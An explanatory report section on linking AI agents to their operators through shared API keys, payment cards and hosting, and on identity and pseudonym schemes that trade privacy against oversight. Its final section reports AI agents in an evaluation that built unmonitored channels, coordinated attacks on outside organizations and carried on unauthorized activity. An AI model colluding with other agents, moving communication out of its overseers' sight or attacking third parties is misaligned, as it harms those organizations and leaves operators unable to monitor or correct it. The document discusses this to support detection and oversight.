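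Public labels may hide how concentrated ownership is. In the *MoltGraph* data, only one X account was linked to more than four agents, but the leaked records imply far more agents per person. The two sources could both be right if many registered accounts never posted and a few people registered enormous numbers of them. An outsider with only the public labels cannot check whether this is the case.

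Technical records can connect agents whose owners appear unrelated. To use a model or post through a programming interface, an agent usually needs a key, a secret string that identifies an account. If forty agents with different registered owners use the same key, one party probably controls them, unless the key has leaked. A shared payment card would be similarly strong evidence.

Shared infrastructure is often much weaker evidence. If 300 of 1,000 agents run at the same hosting company, finding a suspect group among them does little to show who controls it. Sharing a rarely used server would be stronger evidence.

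The absence of a match is also weak evidence of independence, because an operator can register under several names, buy accounts or pay other people to run its agents. Common ownership does not establish collusion, because the agents may do unrelated work or disclose their owner.

### Identity and privacy

Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. The simplest scheme would label every agent with the name of its verified operator. This would let anyone see which agents share an operator, but it would also expose operators who have good reasons to be anonymous.

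A platform could instead verify operators and keep their names private. Analysts outside the platform would have to rely on its findings, and a security flaw could expose the records, as one did at Moltbook.

A third option is for an identity service to verify each operator once and give it a different fixed pseudonym for each platform. All the operator's agents on a forum carry the same pseudonym, so the forum can group them without learning the operator's name. Because the pseudonyms differ between platforms, two forums cannot easily combine their records. The scheme works only if the service stops one operator from obtaining several identities.

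Even pseudonyms can compromise privacy. Suppose one of a person's agents asks about a medical condition and another signs messages with the person's name. If both carry the same pseudonym in public, anyone can connect the person to the condition. If only the platform can see the pseudonym, the risk is smaller, but outsiders can't use it to look for hidden groups.

### Coordination that the operator did not approve

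Ownership records do not show whether an operator knew what its agents were doing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Rose and colleagues recount that agents that should have worked in isolation built unmonitored channels between themselves and used them to coordinate attacks on outside organizations.

In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Nakamura and colleagues cite it when they warn that agents coordinating through message boards may collude. An ownership check would have shown only that the agents all belonged to OpenAI, but a log of the messages on such a board could show that they were working together.

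Message logs can help only if they include the channels that agents use. An operator that records only approved channels would miss any that its agents built themselves, though some of the evidence may be elsewhere. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) describes months of activity by OpenAI agents that the company says it did not authorize. The agents left traces in public records because they relied on public internet services. Fetterman warns that deliberate attackers largely use their own infrastructure, which removes some of those traces.
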